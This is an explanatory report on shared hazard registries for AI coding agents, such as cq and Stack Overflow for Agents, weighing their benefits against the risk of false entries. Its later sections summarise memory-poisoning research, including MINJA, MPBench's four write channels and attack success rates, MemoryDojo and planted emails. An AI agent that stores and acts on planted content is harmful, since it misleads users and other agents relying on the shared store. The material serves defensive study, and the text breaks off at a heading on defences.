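# Shared hazard registries among AI agents and the risk of poisoned common knowledge

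## What a shared hazard registry is

A shared hazard registry is a common store where AI agents record dangers and failures they have encountered, so that other agents can look them up and avoid them. An AI agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Each entry in the registry records what the agent observed, where the observation applies, who reported it and when. The agent that adds an entry is its writer and an agent that consults it is a reader, though one agent is often both.

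Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to connect an online shop to a payment service. Every reply from the service carries a status code, such as 200 for success or 429 for too many requests. At busy times, this service rejects requests but still returns code 200, with the error message inside the reply. Software that checks only the code will count a refused payment as completed. After several failed attempts, the agent finds the cause and makes the software check every reply for an error message. Ordinarily, that finding is lost when the session ends, and the next company's agent has to discover the problem again. With a shared registry, the first agent writes an entry about the problem, and the next agent reads it before writing any code.

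The case comes from Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Its engineers began building a registry called cq in March 2026, and in their first announcement, *cq*, they used the payment company Stripe as the example. They gave no evidence that Stripe's service behaves this way, so the example is best read as an illustration.

### What an entry contains

Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, drafted a format for entries and filled it in for the Stripe case. The observation has three parts: a one-line summary that lets an agent decide whether to load the rest, a longer explanation of the problem, and an action to take (here, checking the reply for an error before treating it as a success). A context field lists the programming languages, the environment and the type of task. Wilson wants the context to affect only how high an entry ranks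 in a search, so an agent working in Python should still find an entry that a TypeScript agent wrote if the problem has nothing to do with the language.

The next group of fields indicates how far to believe the entry. The sample has a severity of "high", a confidence of 0.94, 847 confirmations and 312 contributing organisations. Wilson counts confirmations and organisations separately because three confirmations from three independent organisations may be worth more than 800 from two. These figures are illustrative. The sample dates the first observation to January 2025 and the latest confirmation to February 2026, both before work on cq started.

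Each entry also has an approval history, which records the person who approved each move to a wider audience and when they did so. This approval is a limited guarantee. Wilson concedes that a reviewer can judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe, but cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. Finally, each entry has an expiry rule, under which its confidence starts to fall after 90 days without a fresh confirmation.

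The format that cq's software actually uses is narrower. The table compares the draft with version 0.3.1, which Mozilla.ai documents in *Schema*.

| Field | Sample value in the draft | Version 0.3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, detail, action | The Stripe case | Required |
| Context | Three languages, server-side, API integration | Optional, without the environment |
| Severity | High | Absent |
| Confidence | 0.94 | Optional, starts at 0.5 |
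| Confirmations | 847 | Optional, starts at 1 |
| Contributing organisations | 312 | Absent |
| Writer's identifier | A user number | Optional |
| Approval history | Two approvals, with names and times | Absent from the entry; a separate review record holds the latest decision |
| Expiry rule | Confidence decays after 90 days | Absent; the entry keeps the date of the last confirmation |

The missing count of organisations matters more than the other gaps because of how the software computes confidence. A new entry starts at 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag (a report that the entry is stale, incorrect or a duplicate) subtracts 0.15, within limits of 0 and 1. Five confirmations therefore take a new entry to full confidence, whether they come from five companies or one. A confirmation request contains only the entry's identifier, so the confirming agent cannot record what it observed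 there.

Confidence also plays no part in the order of search results. The software ranks entries by relevance:

$$\text{relevance} = 0.55\,D + 0.15\,L + 0.15\,F + 0.15\,P$$

$D$ is the number of subject tags that the query and the entry share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. $L$, $F$ and $P$ are each 1 if the language, framework or pattern, respectively, matches and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that searches for "api", "payments" and "stripe" shares two of four distinct tags with Wilson's sample entry, so $D$ is 0.5. If only the language also matches, the relevance is 0.275 + 0.15 = 0.425. A disputed entry whose tags matched the query better would rank above it. Wilson and Nissani (2026), in *Colloquy (cq)*, leave the reading agent to account for the confidence score, and they hope for no more than "a mild guardrail" against corrupted entries.

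### From one agent to the public

Wilson's design has three levels. At the first, an agent keeps entries in a small database on its own machine, where they persist between sessions. At the second, the agents of one organisation share a store, which can include facts useful only to that organisation, such as that its database needs a 30-second timeout. The third level is a public store. An entry moves up a level only after a person approves it, and the original stays where it was, so an organisation keeps its entry even if it isn't accepted into the public store.

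Before an entry moves to the public level, an agent removes company-specific details, and this can change what the entry claims. In one of Wilson's invented examples, agents at a financial firm find that an internal service needs a 15-second timeout during batch processing, although its documentation specifies 5 seconds. The public version advises that internal services in general may need three times their documented timeout during batch processing. Twelve agents had confirmed the original claim, but no agent had tested the general one, which covers services that none of them had used.

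Mozilla.ai opened a hosted version in spring 2026, some weeks before Stack Overflow launched the rival store described below. According to the launch post, *cq exchange*, anyone could sign in, keep private entries and let their agents search the public store. Outsiders could not add or nominate public entries; Mozilla.ai's staff filled the public store while they built a way for others to contribute. This seems to have stayed the same for months, since an August 2026 copy of the project's README, *cq*, still has outside nominations on the roadmap. In late November, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Architecture* still described the whole public level as a long-term vision. That is weak evidence that outsiders still could not contribute, because the page was out of date; a readable public store had existed since spring.

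Outside agents did get a public store to write to in June 2026, when Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, released a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents. One of its three types of post is for debugging notes and "hazard discoveries". The agent drafts the post and its human owner reviews the draft before publication. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) places the service beside cq as an answer to the same problem, with the difference that Stack Overflow could attach it to reputation and moderation systems it already ran. The service was still running on 2 December 2026, when a podcast, PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, discussed how its verification and trust scores work. Use had grown as well: EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported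 that people were at one point creating agents on it at up to ten times the earlier rate. (That is a figure for agents, and an agent need not ever write an entry.)

### Two older systems that do the same job

Vehicles have exchanged warnings like these for longer. In vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, cars and roadside equipment send one another short radio messages. A car whose wheels slip on ice can broadcast the position, time and kind of hazard, and a car a few hundred metres behind can slow down before its driver sees anything. The sender signs the message digitally so that the receiver can check that it came from an enrolled device. Often there is no central store, and each vehicle keeps its own short list of current hazards and drops each one as it expires. The largest difference from cq is that the next car may reach the ice in ten seconds, which is too soon for anyone to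 review the warning, so the vehicles have to do any checking themselves.

The other precedent is threat intelligence, the records of attackers' addresses, files and methods that organisations share to block attacks. A company that detects an attack publishes the network address it came from in a feed, a list that other companies' firewalls load automatically. STIX, a widely used format for these records, has fields for confidence, an end date and withdrawal, much like Wilson's draft. Feeds vary greatly in quality. Unlike a patch of ice, an attacker can also read the feed and move to a new address. The old address may then pass to an innocent business, and every firewall that still holds the entry will block that business.

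### Shared facts and common knowledge

A hundred agents can each know about the payment service's misleading code without any of them knowing that the others know. Philosophers and economists reserve the term common knowledge for something stronger. Let $E$ be a fact, and let $K_i E$ mean that agent $i$ knows $E$. The group has mutual knowledge of $E$, written $E^1$, if $K_i E$ holds for every agent in the group. $E^2$ means that every agent also knows $E^1$, and so on. $E$ is common knowledge when $E^n$ holds for every $n \geq 1$.

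The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) why nobody has to work through an infinite list of such thoughts. His account needs only a public state of affairs with three properties: everyone has reason to believe that it holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone else has reason to believe this too, and it indicates to everyone that $E$ is true. The higher levels then follow if group members can rely on one another to reason the same way. The economist Robert Aumann formalized the idea mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Given its information, each agent cannot tell certain possible situations apart. $E$ is common knowledge if it is true in the actual situation and in every situation that a chain of such uncertainties can reach: those that agent A cannot rule out, those that B could not rule out if one of A's possibilities were the real one, and so on.

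The difference matters when the right response to a hazard depends on what other agents do. For example, two agents might each maintain one of two programs that exchange messages, and each might discover separately that the old message format corrupts data. If only one switches to the new format, the connection breaks, so each should switch only if it expects the other to. Without that expectation, both keep the old format even though both know about the hazard. If the same fact is instead recorded in a store that both agents consult before every task, and each knows that the other does this, the entry is a public state of affairs of the kind Lewis described. Each agent can expect the other to have read it and to expect the same in return, so they can plan to switch together.

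A real registry doesn't give a group full common knowledge. A cq search returns five entries by default and at most 50, so two agents with different search tags may see different parts of the same store. Each agent can only guess that the other has probably read a given entry. "Poisoned common knowledge" is a loose name for the common belief that forms when every agent reads and trusts a false entry, because in Aumann's framework nobody can know something false. Agents can plan together just as well on a false belief. If the report of corrupted data was wrong, the two agents still switch together, so neither can take the other's switch as evidence that the report was right.

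### Missed hazards and false alarms

A registry can fail its readers by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. A missed hazard is one that is real and applies to the reader, but the reader gets no warning, perhaps because no agent published one or because the search did not return it. A false alarm is a warning about a hazard that does not exist or does not apply to the reader. For example, an entry about a fault in Stripe's status codes could be true when an agent writes it and become a false alarm once Stripe fixes the fault.

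How bad each error is depends on what the entry advises. Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real and applies, $H$ the loss if the reader runs into it unprepared, and $C$ the loss from taking the precaution. If the precaution works, following the entry is worth it on average when $pH > C$, or $p > C/H$. Suppose an unhandled payment error takes 100 minutes to repair. A check for an error message takes one minute to add, so an agent should add it even if the entry has only a 2% chance of being right. If the entry advised moving to another payment company, which would take 80 minutes, the agent should be more than 80% sure before doing so. A single confidence threshold would therefore be wrong for many entries. To estimate $H$, a reader would need the severity field that version 0.3.1 of cq leaves out.

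An attacker can try to cause either false alarms or missed hazards. A false entry can frighten agents away from a sound product, and Wilson worries that well-funded companies will pay to fill the store with advice to use their own services. False flags can discredit a correct warning. In cq, four of them lower a new, correct entry from 0.5 to zero. Stricter conditions for publishing prevent some false alarms but cause more hazards to be missed.

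Wilson and Nissani compared the risks of a fully open cq to those of social media. In May 2026 they were still planning to test how often corrupted entries would surface in ordinary use, and whether they would leave coding agents stuck in more loops of repeated errors. Agents already have somewhere to publish, but it is unclear whether they should, and under what conditions.

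## What agents gain from shared warnings

Without a shared store, each agent has to discover hazards alone, so a group of agents repeats the same discovery many times. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, found signs of this in the July 2026 logs of a research computing cluster at Harvard. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for human users. Agents learned from their failures in this way within a session, but started the next session without those lessons. Among users who worked through agents and had failures, 57% had at least one failure that recurred in the same way on another occasion, with a median gap of 9.1 hours.

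Each of those repeats happened within one user's work, so private notes could have prevented it. The evidence for a gain across users is less direct. Zheng and colleagues counted 2.1 million jobs that ran the same applications as other users' jobs, and they concluded that users run into each of the cluster's pitfalls separately. They did not count how often one user's agents ran into a failure that another user's agents had already solved.

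### A model of the saving

Suppose that $N$ agents work on similar tasks and that each meets a certain hazard with probability $q$, at a loss of $L$. The first agent to meet it pays in full and publishes an entry, which averts a share $h$ of the later losses. ($h$ is below 1 because some searches miss the entry and some readers ignore it.) The registry also contains false warnings. If each agent heeds $f$ of them for every real hazard, at a cost of $c$ each, the group's net saving is about

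$$S \approx (Nq - 1)\,L\,h - N f c$$

If 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of meeting a hazard that takes 50 minutes from each agent it affects, about 20 will meet it, 19 of them after the first. If the entry averts 80% of those later losses, it saves 19 × 50 × 0.8 = 760 minutes. If each agent also heeds an average of $f = 0.5$ false warnings and loses one minute to each, the group loses 500 minutes. The net saving is then 260 minutes, and it falls to zero at $f = 0.76$. One-minute false warnings can outweigh a 50-minute hazard because they can delay all 1,000 agents, while only about 20 meet the hazard.

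The formula assumes that agents meet the hazard one after another, with enough time between them to publish an entry. If $k$ agents meet it before the entry is available, the 1 in the formula becomes $k$. With the same numbers, $k = 8$ turns the saving of 260 minutes into a loss of 20. This could easily happen when a company starts hundreds of agents on similar tasks at once, or when an entry waits a day for a person to approve it.

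The short formula, $Nq - 1$, also assumes that the hazard is common. The exact expected number of later losses is $Nq - 1 + (1-q)^N$. The last term is negligible for 1,000 agents, but for 50 agents the short formula gives zero later losses and the exact one gives 0.36.

Finally, the formula leaves out the time agents spend reading and following a true warning. If all 1,000 agents took a one-minute precaution against the hazard, they would spend 1,000 minutes to save 760. The registry therefore has to show the warning only to agents that are likely to meet the hazard. Reading alone would use up the whole saving if it took each agent 16 seconds.

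### Experiments in which sharing helped

The largest effect comes from a very small test, part of a suite called NP-Bench. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, built a code repository with two login modules that offered the same function. The team had approved only one of them, and nothing in the code indicated which. One session recorded the decision, and a fresh agent in a later session had to choose a module. Access to the record reduced the rate of repeated mistakes from 1.00 to 0.00 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with five runs per condition.

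The starting rate of 1.00 is odd because agents without the record described the two modules as a tie and guessed, and a fair guess would be right half the time. Both models must have favoured the unapproved module, so the fall might have been much smaller in a scenario with the approval reversed. The finding that agents followed the record in every run is more reliable.

In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) extended ExpeL, an agent that draws general rules from its past attempts, so that ten copies could share their rules and successful attempts. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. The sharing agents reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a lone agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate.

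Sharing divided the work among the ten agents, so each reached a given level after a tenth as many attempts of its own. It did not reduce the total experience needed, because ten agents answering 50 questions each also make 500 attempts. Both conditions also seem to have used the same 50 questions in ten different orders, so an agent could often find its question already solved in the store. That would be rarer in ordinary work.

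Those agents shared successes, whereas a hazard registry mostly stores failures. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, compared the two. A separate agent turned each failed attempt into a short record of the route tried, the kind of failure and a recommended alternative. The next agent had to adopt or reject each record and give a reason. On a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, a second try without a record left the pass rate at 31.6%, while a second try with one record raised it to 36.8%. These percentages would fit a set of 38 tasks, so the gain would be two tasks.

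Wang then built a bank of 43 failure records and 15 success records from work on a family of equations for waves and currents, and gave agents three new problems of that kind. Agents without the bank solved none, agents with only the success records solved one, and agents with only the failure records solved all three. Wang's explanation is that a method that works on one problem may fail on a related one, and a failure record marks where it stops working. On a different system of equations, the bank raised the number of solved tasks from zero to two out of four. The samples are tiny, but of the records used in these experiments, Wang's are the most like what a hazard registry would hold.

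Lessons can also carry over between quite different kinds of programming. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested agents on six coding benchmarks. For each benchmark, the agents had only memories from the others. With GPT-5-mini, the average success rate rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 52.3% to 56.0%. Calculated from the scores on each benchmark, that is an increase from 257 to 275 solved tasks out of 491. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points.

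The 3.7-point gain came from short general lessons. Raw logs of earlier attempts raised the average by only 1.1 points and lowered the score on one benchmark from 31.5% to 27.0%. In one failure, an agent copied commands from a log and got an error because the details did not fit its task. Memories written by another model also helped, though usually less than a model's own. On three benchmarks with a single try per task, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 51.5% to 54.3% with its own memories, to 51.8% with those of one other model, and to 52.8% with those of another. This matters for a public registry because most entries would come from agents unlike the one reading them.

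Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured how much agents gain from other users' experience. Their system, ShareMem, lets agents share procedures while keeping each user's preferences private. In a test on recorded web pages, they divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that each task's website was new to its user but familiar to another. They compared ShareMem with a version that limited each agent to its own user's memory. Sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points across four models. The gains were smaller on a benchmark of personal service tasks (1.25 to 2.46 points) and on one of coding over many sessions (0.16 to 2.91 points).

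They then varied how much the users already knew. When a user's own memory covered about half of the relevant websites, the gain for one model fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. At 99% coverage it was −0.13. The model of repeated discovery would predict this, since an agent saves nothing by reading about a hazard it has already met.

### Experiments in which it did not help

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, found that the same memory can help one model and harm another. They condensed each of 300 records of solved programming tasks into a document of about 270 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The document described how the earlier agent had located, understood and fixed the fault, and how it had checked the fix. Before starting on a new bug, an agent read the document that seemed most relevant. The table shows how many of 99 bugs each model fixed.

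| Model | Without memory | With the document | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | −2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that memory helps agents within a band of ability and hurts the strongest ones. Their results give some support for the band's upper limit but none for the lower, because the weakest model gained as much as any. Most of the changes are also small enough to be chance. Each result comes from one run, and when they ran Sonnet 4.5 three times without memory, it fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs. The drop for Opus 4.8 is harder to dismiss. It fixed between 39 and 42 bugs with each of the four forms of memory they tried. One of these supplied the document from the task that the benchmark labels as related, so poor search cannot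 explain the whole drop. Their explanation is that a strong agent would have found the fault unaided, and that reading about someone else's fix displaces its own reasoning.

Kim and colleagues didn't find the same trend. Of their three models, the one with the lowest score gained the least. But all three were of roughly similar ability, so the results provide little evidence about the most capable models.

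General background can also raise agents' costs without clearly improving their results. Many code repositories now contain a context file, often named AGENTS.md, that describes the project to coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with and without such files on 438 tasks. Agent-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points and also increased costs. All of these differences in success rate were small enough to be due to chance.

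*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also reports no measurable gain in correctness in three Python repositories, although its sample could not rule out a benefit smaller than about 10 to 15 points. The evidence on running time and amount of output is less consistent. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AGENTS.md files reduced both.

Results differ on whether a registry improves as it grows. In Kim and colleagues' tests, success rose as they enlarged the pool from a quarter of its entries to all of them. Hu and colleagues found the opposite on their coding benchmark. They compared a store in which an agent could merge and delete entries with one that only accumulated them. The table gives the results for the three groups of tasks.

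| Group | Entries, edited store | Score | Entries, growing store | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 69.3 | 462 | 62.7 |
| Second | 17 | 66.9 | 467 | 65.7 |
| Third | 1 | 71.7 | 493 | 68.6 |

In the third group, a store with a single shared entry did better than one with 493. Readers received at most five entries, so near-duplicates probably crowded out more useful ones. The growing store also used a different method to extract lessons, which may account for some of the gap. Kim and colleagues added memories from many different tasks, so their larger pools were more varied. The two findings are compatible if new kinds of lesson help and repeats of old ones do harm. cq is prone to such repeats, since many agents may write up the same fault in slightly different words.

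Growth also does little good if the new entries are poor. Hu and colleagues' web test normally drew its lessons from human demonstrations. When they used agents' own attempts instead, the success rate fell by 5.90 points with sharing and by 1.53 points without it. Sharing had started 4.10 points ahead, so it ended about 0.3 points behind. Those agents had no better source, and a hazard registry written by agents would be in a similar position. Filtering is a partial remedy, because when Hu and colleagues admitted only the more successful attempts, they also left agents with less to read.

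### Why strong models still need some facts

A capable model can usually find a fault and test its fix without advice like the bug-fixing documents in REM. But it cannot deduce which of two identical login modules a team approved last week, as in Muku's test, because neither its training nor the code contains the answer. It also cannot deduce that a service behaves differently from its documentation. In the payment example, an agent that tests the service at a quiet time will see correct status codes, and careful reasoning will not reveal the problem.

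In the model above, greater ability lowers $q$ for hazards that an agent can foresee. Suppose a stronger agent avoids half of these hazards unaided, so that $q$ falls from 2% to 1%. The entry now saves 9 × 50 × 0.8 = 360 minutes, but false warnings still waste 500, so the net result changes from 260 minutes saved to 140 lost. For a hazard that no agent can foresee, $q$ stays at 2% and the entry still saves a net 260 minutes.

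Gloaguen and colleagues' results fit this account. Their agents followed specific instructions in the context files but gained nothing from repository overviews, which mostly repeated what the agents could learn by reading the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only what agents need and cannot find in the project's README, such as unusual conventions. Kim and colleagues' lessons were largely general habits, such as inspecting the code first and checking each edit. These lessons helped GPT-5-mini, but a model that already has the habits would have less to gain.

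In another of Muku's tests, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while a second agent wrote code that used the field. When the second agent, running Opus 4.8, was warned only that a teammate might be editing something, it used the old field in all 15 runs. When it received the exact change and a plan for the order of the edits before starting, it succeeded in all 15 runs. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with the same information, so an agent also needs some ability to act on what it is told. The warnings differed in both timing and detail, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

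The evidence for this distinction comes from comparing separate experiments. Muku used hand-built scenarios, and the REM documents mixed general method with details of one earlier fix. A more direct test would give a strong model both kinds of entry on the same tasks. If the distinction holds, a registry for strong models should favour local rules and undocumented behaviour over good practice.

The timing of a warning also matters. *Sentry* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Lessons about past failures that stayed in view throughout a task did more harm when the failure didn't occur than good when it did. The same lessons worked better when the agent saw them only after the failure had begun. This delay keeps warnings from agents that don't need them, where most of the harm in the model arises. It works for a failed search, which an agent can repeat,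 but it would be too late for a command that deletes a customer's data. Entries about irreversible losses therefore have to reach the agent beforehand.

### What vehicles gain

A shared warning can tell a vehicle something it could not work out itself. A car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) cannot detect a child behind a parked van, however good the car's software is. At 50 km/h, a car with a one-second reaction time and hard braking needs about 28 metres to stop. If the child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time. An oncoming car may detect the child two seconds earlier from the other side of the van. If it broadcasts the child's position at once, the first car gains another 28 metres in which to brake.

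Unlike in the coding case, the oncoming car loses nothing by discovering the hazard, so the "− 1" for the first discovery disappears from the formula. A warning can therefore be worth sending even if only one other car uses it. However, a sender can forge a warning, and a false one can cause sudden braking in traffic.

Xu, Xiang and colleagues measured how much sharing information helps cars detect other vehicles in *OPV2V* (2022), a collection of simulated driving scenes with several connected cars. They scored detection by average precision, which falls when a system misses vehicles or reports ones that aren't there. One widely used lidar detector scored about 60% when each car relied on its own sensors and nearly 80% when the cars exchanged lists of the vehicles they had detected, the form of sharing closest to a registry entry. The simulation measured only detection, so it doesn't show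 how many collisions the extra detections would prevent.

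## How false entries get in

A false entry can enter a registry in three ways. A hostile participant can write one deliberately. In the payment example, a competitor might publish an entry claiming that Stripe loses payments. An honest agent can also read false content elsewhere and store it as its own finding, as a coding agent might after seeing the same claim in a forum post. Finally, an honest agent can be mistaken about what it saw. The coding agent might see payments fail because of its own bug and blame Stripe.

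Verifying members helps mainly against hostile participants. A registry can require every writer to prove its identity and can expel one that lies, but an outsider can still plant false content on a web page where a member's agent will read it and report it. That agent has a valid account and a well-meaning owner, and its earlier entries may all be accurate. If the registry deletes the false entry, the page can still mislead the next member's agent. Genuine members also make honest mistakes, but those aren't chosen to do damage. Planted content is the greater danger for a registry with verified members because an outsider can choose which product to discredit and put the claim in front of many members' agents.

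### Hostile participants

When several users share an agent's memory, one hostile user's entries can affect everyone's later answers. *SMSR* (2026) points out that agents write to their memory during ordinary use, so an attacker can use the same route that makes memory useful. MINJA, a 2025 attack that exploited this, got a false record into the shared memory in about 98% of attempts.

Threat intelligence has had hostile writers for longer. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) described a campaign that Google had just discovered, in which state-backed attackers used fake accounts and blog posts about software flaws to draw researchers away from credible sources. To test whether a machine could write convincing fakes, Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, vulnerability records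 and technical reports. Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, then judged a mixture of real and fake texts without looking anything up. They marked 220 of the 280 fakes and 206 of the 280 genuine texts as true, so they accepted about three-quarters of all the texts and were right slightly less than half the time.

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study in which people, whatever their background, could not recognise machine-written threat reports. Fake text also misleads models. In *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025), ChatGPT-4o had a false-positive rate of 75% when classifying threat reports.

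These results matter for cq and Stack Overflow for Agents because both rely on a person to approve public entries. Their reviewers can search the web, unlike the professionals in the 2021 test, but a search helps least when the hazard is new. As Jia and colleagues note, little has yet appeared about an emerging threat, so an attacker can supply much of what a search returns. In one of their five test questions on hacking groups, every document that the system retrieved was a planted one. (The system gave no answer.)

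### Outsiders and the four write channels

Much of the early research on poisoning gave the attacker more access than an outsider would have. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) rejects several of its assumptions as impractical. AgentPoison required direct access to the memory store. MINJA required the attacker to give the agent requests, which for a personal assistant would mean having its owner's password. Zombie Agents worked through web pages, but the agent had to store the same content hundreds of times, so a memory that drops duplicates would defeat it. The paper also objects that Zombie Agents and MemoryGraft were tested on purpose-built agents, so the results are weak evidence about existing ones.

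The objection that MINJA requires the attacker to have user access holds for a personal assistant but not for a public registry, where an attacker can sign up. Human approval is then the main obstacle to adding a false entry.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker outside the system who can only place content where the agent will come across it. The attacker cannot read or edit the agent's memory, pose as its user or find out which model it runs on. The paper also excludes memories that several users share, so its results describe how false content enters one agent's own notes, before that agent publishes to a registry.

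They identify four write channels:

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | An instruction to remember something | The instruction |
| Standing rule | Any content that seems to fit a general rule, such as "save useful information" | The model's judgement |
| Summary | The session ends or the agent runs out of working space | The model's summary |
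| Procedure | The agent completes a task or recovers from an error | The model's view of what would be worth repeating |

A hazard entry would usually come through the standing rule or the procedure channel, because the agent itself decides that a finding is worth recording.

Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where the rules about what to save are vague and the instructions for summarizing do not tell the model to treat untrusted sources differently. The other five are in the surrounding software. It does not check content before storing it, and it does not check new procedures. Content from all sources sits together in the agent's working context. Outside content can influence when the agent makes a summary. Some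 agents also revise their own procedures and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, so later revisions build on a planted step.

### What MPBench found

Dash and colleagues then built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks across seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and running code. They tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. The table shows how often each of six classes of attack got false content into memory, and how often the stored content influenced a later session.

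| What the attack achieves | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | Then acted on | HERMES: stored | Then acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys an outside command to remember something | Direct command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A planted command takes effect after the user agrees to something | Direct command | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A repeated claim survives into the summary | Summary | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
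| A false fact passes as useful knowledge | Standing rule | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| An invented record passes as past experience | Standing rule | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A harmful step enters a reusable procedure | Procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

An attack has to pass both stages to do harm. Multiplying the two rates for each class, then averaging over the five classes that apply to both agents, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES.

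Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write to and retrieve from memory more aggressively are easier to exploit. HERMES saves information under a more permissive rule and summarises its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributes. A better test would change one setting at a time within the same agent.

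If the explanation is right, registries face a conflict. Agents can coordinate on a shared warning most easily if they all consult the registry before every task, but that habit would make them read it more like HERMES does.

The false facts and invented records most resemble a false hazard entry. They contain no suspicious command, and HERMES stored most of them. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that planted memories misled most of the agents it tested, and that many seemed to trust whatever they retrieved. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents with low failure rates on single requests were still vulnerable when the planted content took effect during a later request. Stored procedures were the most vulnerable kind of memory.

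A model has some protection against claims that contradict its training. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that false facts of this kind corrected themselves, while planted preferences and personas persisted. This protection is little help to a registry, because its most valuable entries concern facts missing from the model's training, and the model has no earlier knowledge with which to reject a false entry about them.

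### How far one planted text reaches

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after an agent reads planted content once. The attacker could add text to the result of a single tool call, such as a document or message the agent opened, but could not change the user's requests, the memory software or any later result. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, a workplace chat service. *MemoryDojo* compared five memory systems across 155 sequences of tasks. The table gives the results for the model GPT-5.6-Luna, counting a task as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

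| Memory system | Planted text stored | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined text | Later tasks affected, after long ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 21% | 44% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 8% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 99% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 8% | 21% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 98% | 20% | 30% | 5.3% |

A second language model produced the refined texts by revising the content to suit each memory system. The refined texts also worked, with varying success, on three other models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

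The damage did not depend only on how much planted text a system stored. Graphiti stored nearly all of it, but few later tasks were affected. Graphiti keeps full records of each session but returns only short facts about how things are related, and in one banking run those facts left out the planted instruction. Mem0 stored less of the planted text, probably because it uses a model to extract facts and discards the rest. A registry that accepts only short structured entries might gain some of this protection against planted commands, but it would gain less against a false hazard, which fits easily into that format.

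In the last column, each memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, and the tasks came from all four areas. The planted text was mixed in with much more material, but 45% of the runs with Memora still had at least one affected task. A large registry might not dilute a false entry in the same way. cq ranks entries by how well their tags match the query, so thousands of entries about databases would not lower the rank of a false one about Stripe.

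Torres and colleagues found higher success rates with an attacker who could only send an email or a calendar invitation to an office assistant. They tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs: A-Mem, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL, the agent that Yamanaka and colleagues extended with shared rules. Each design ran on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the assistants stored the planted content in 98% of tests and acted on it in about 60%.

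Much of the difference from MemoryDojo probably comes from what each study counted. Torres and colleagues ended each test with a request that the attacker had planned for, while Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted every later task, related or not. A registry is closer to the planned case, because an agent that searches for "stripe" and "payments" is the reader that a false entry about Stripe is meant for.

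ExpeL was the most resistant design, with rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to its use of memories as examples of earlier attempts rather than as established facts. An agent could treat registry entries the same way. However, ExpeL was also by far the most vulnerable design to ordinary prompt injection, in which a planted command takes effect at once, and it followed 92% of those commands.

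### What defences cost

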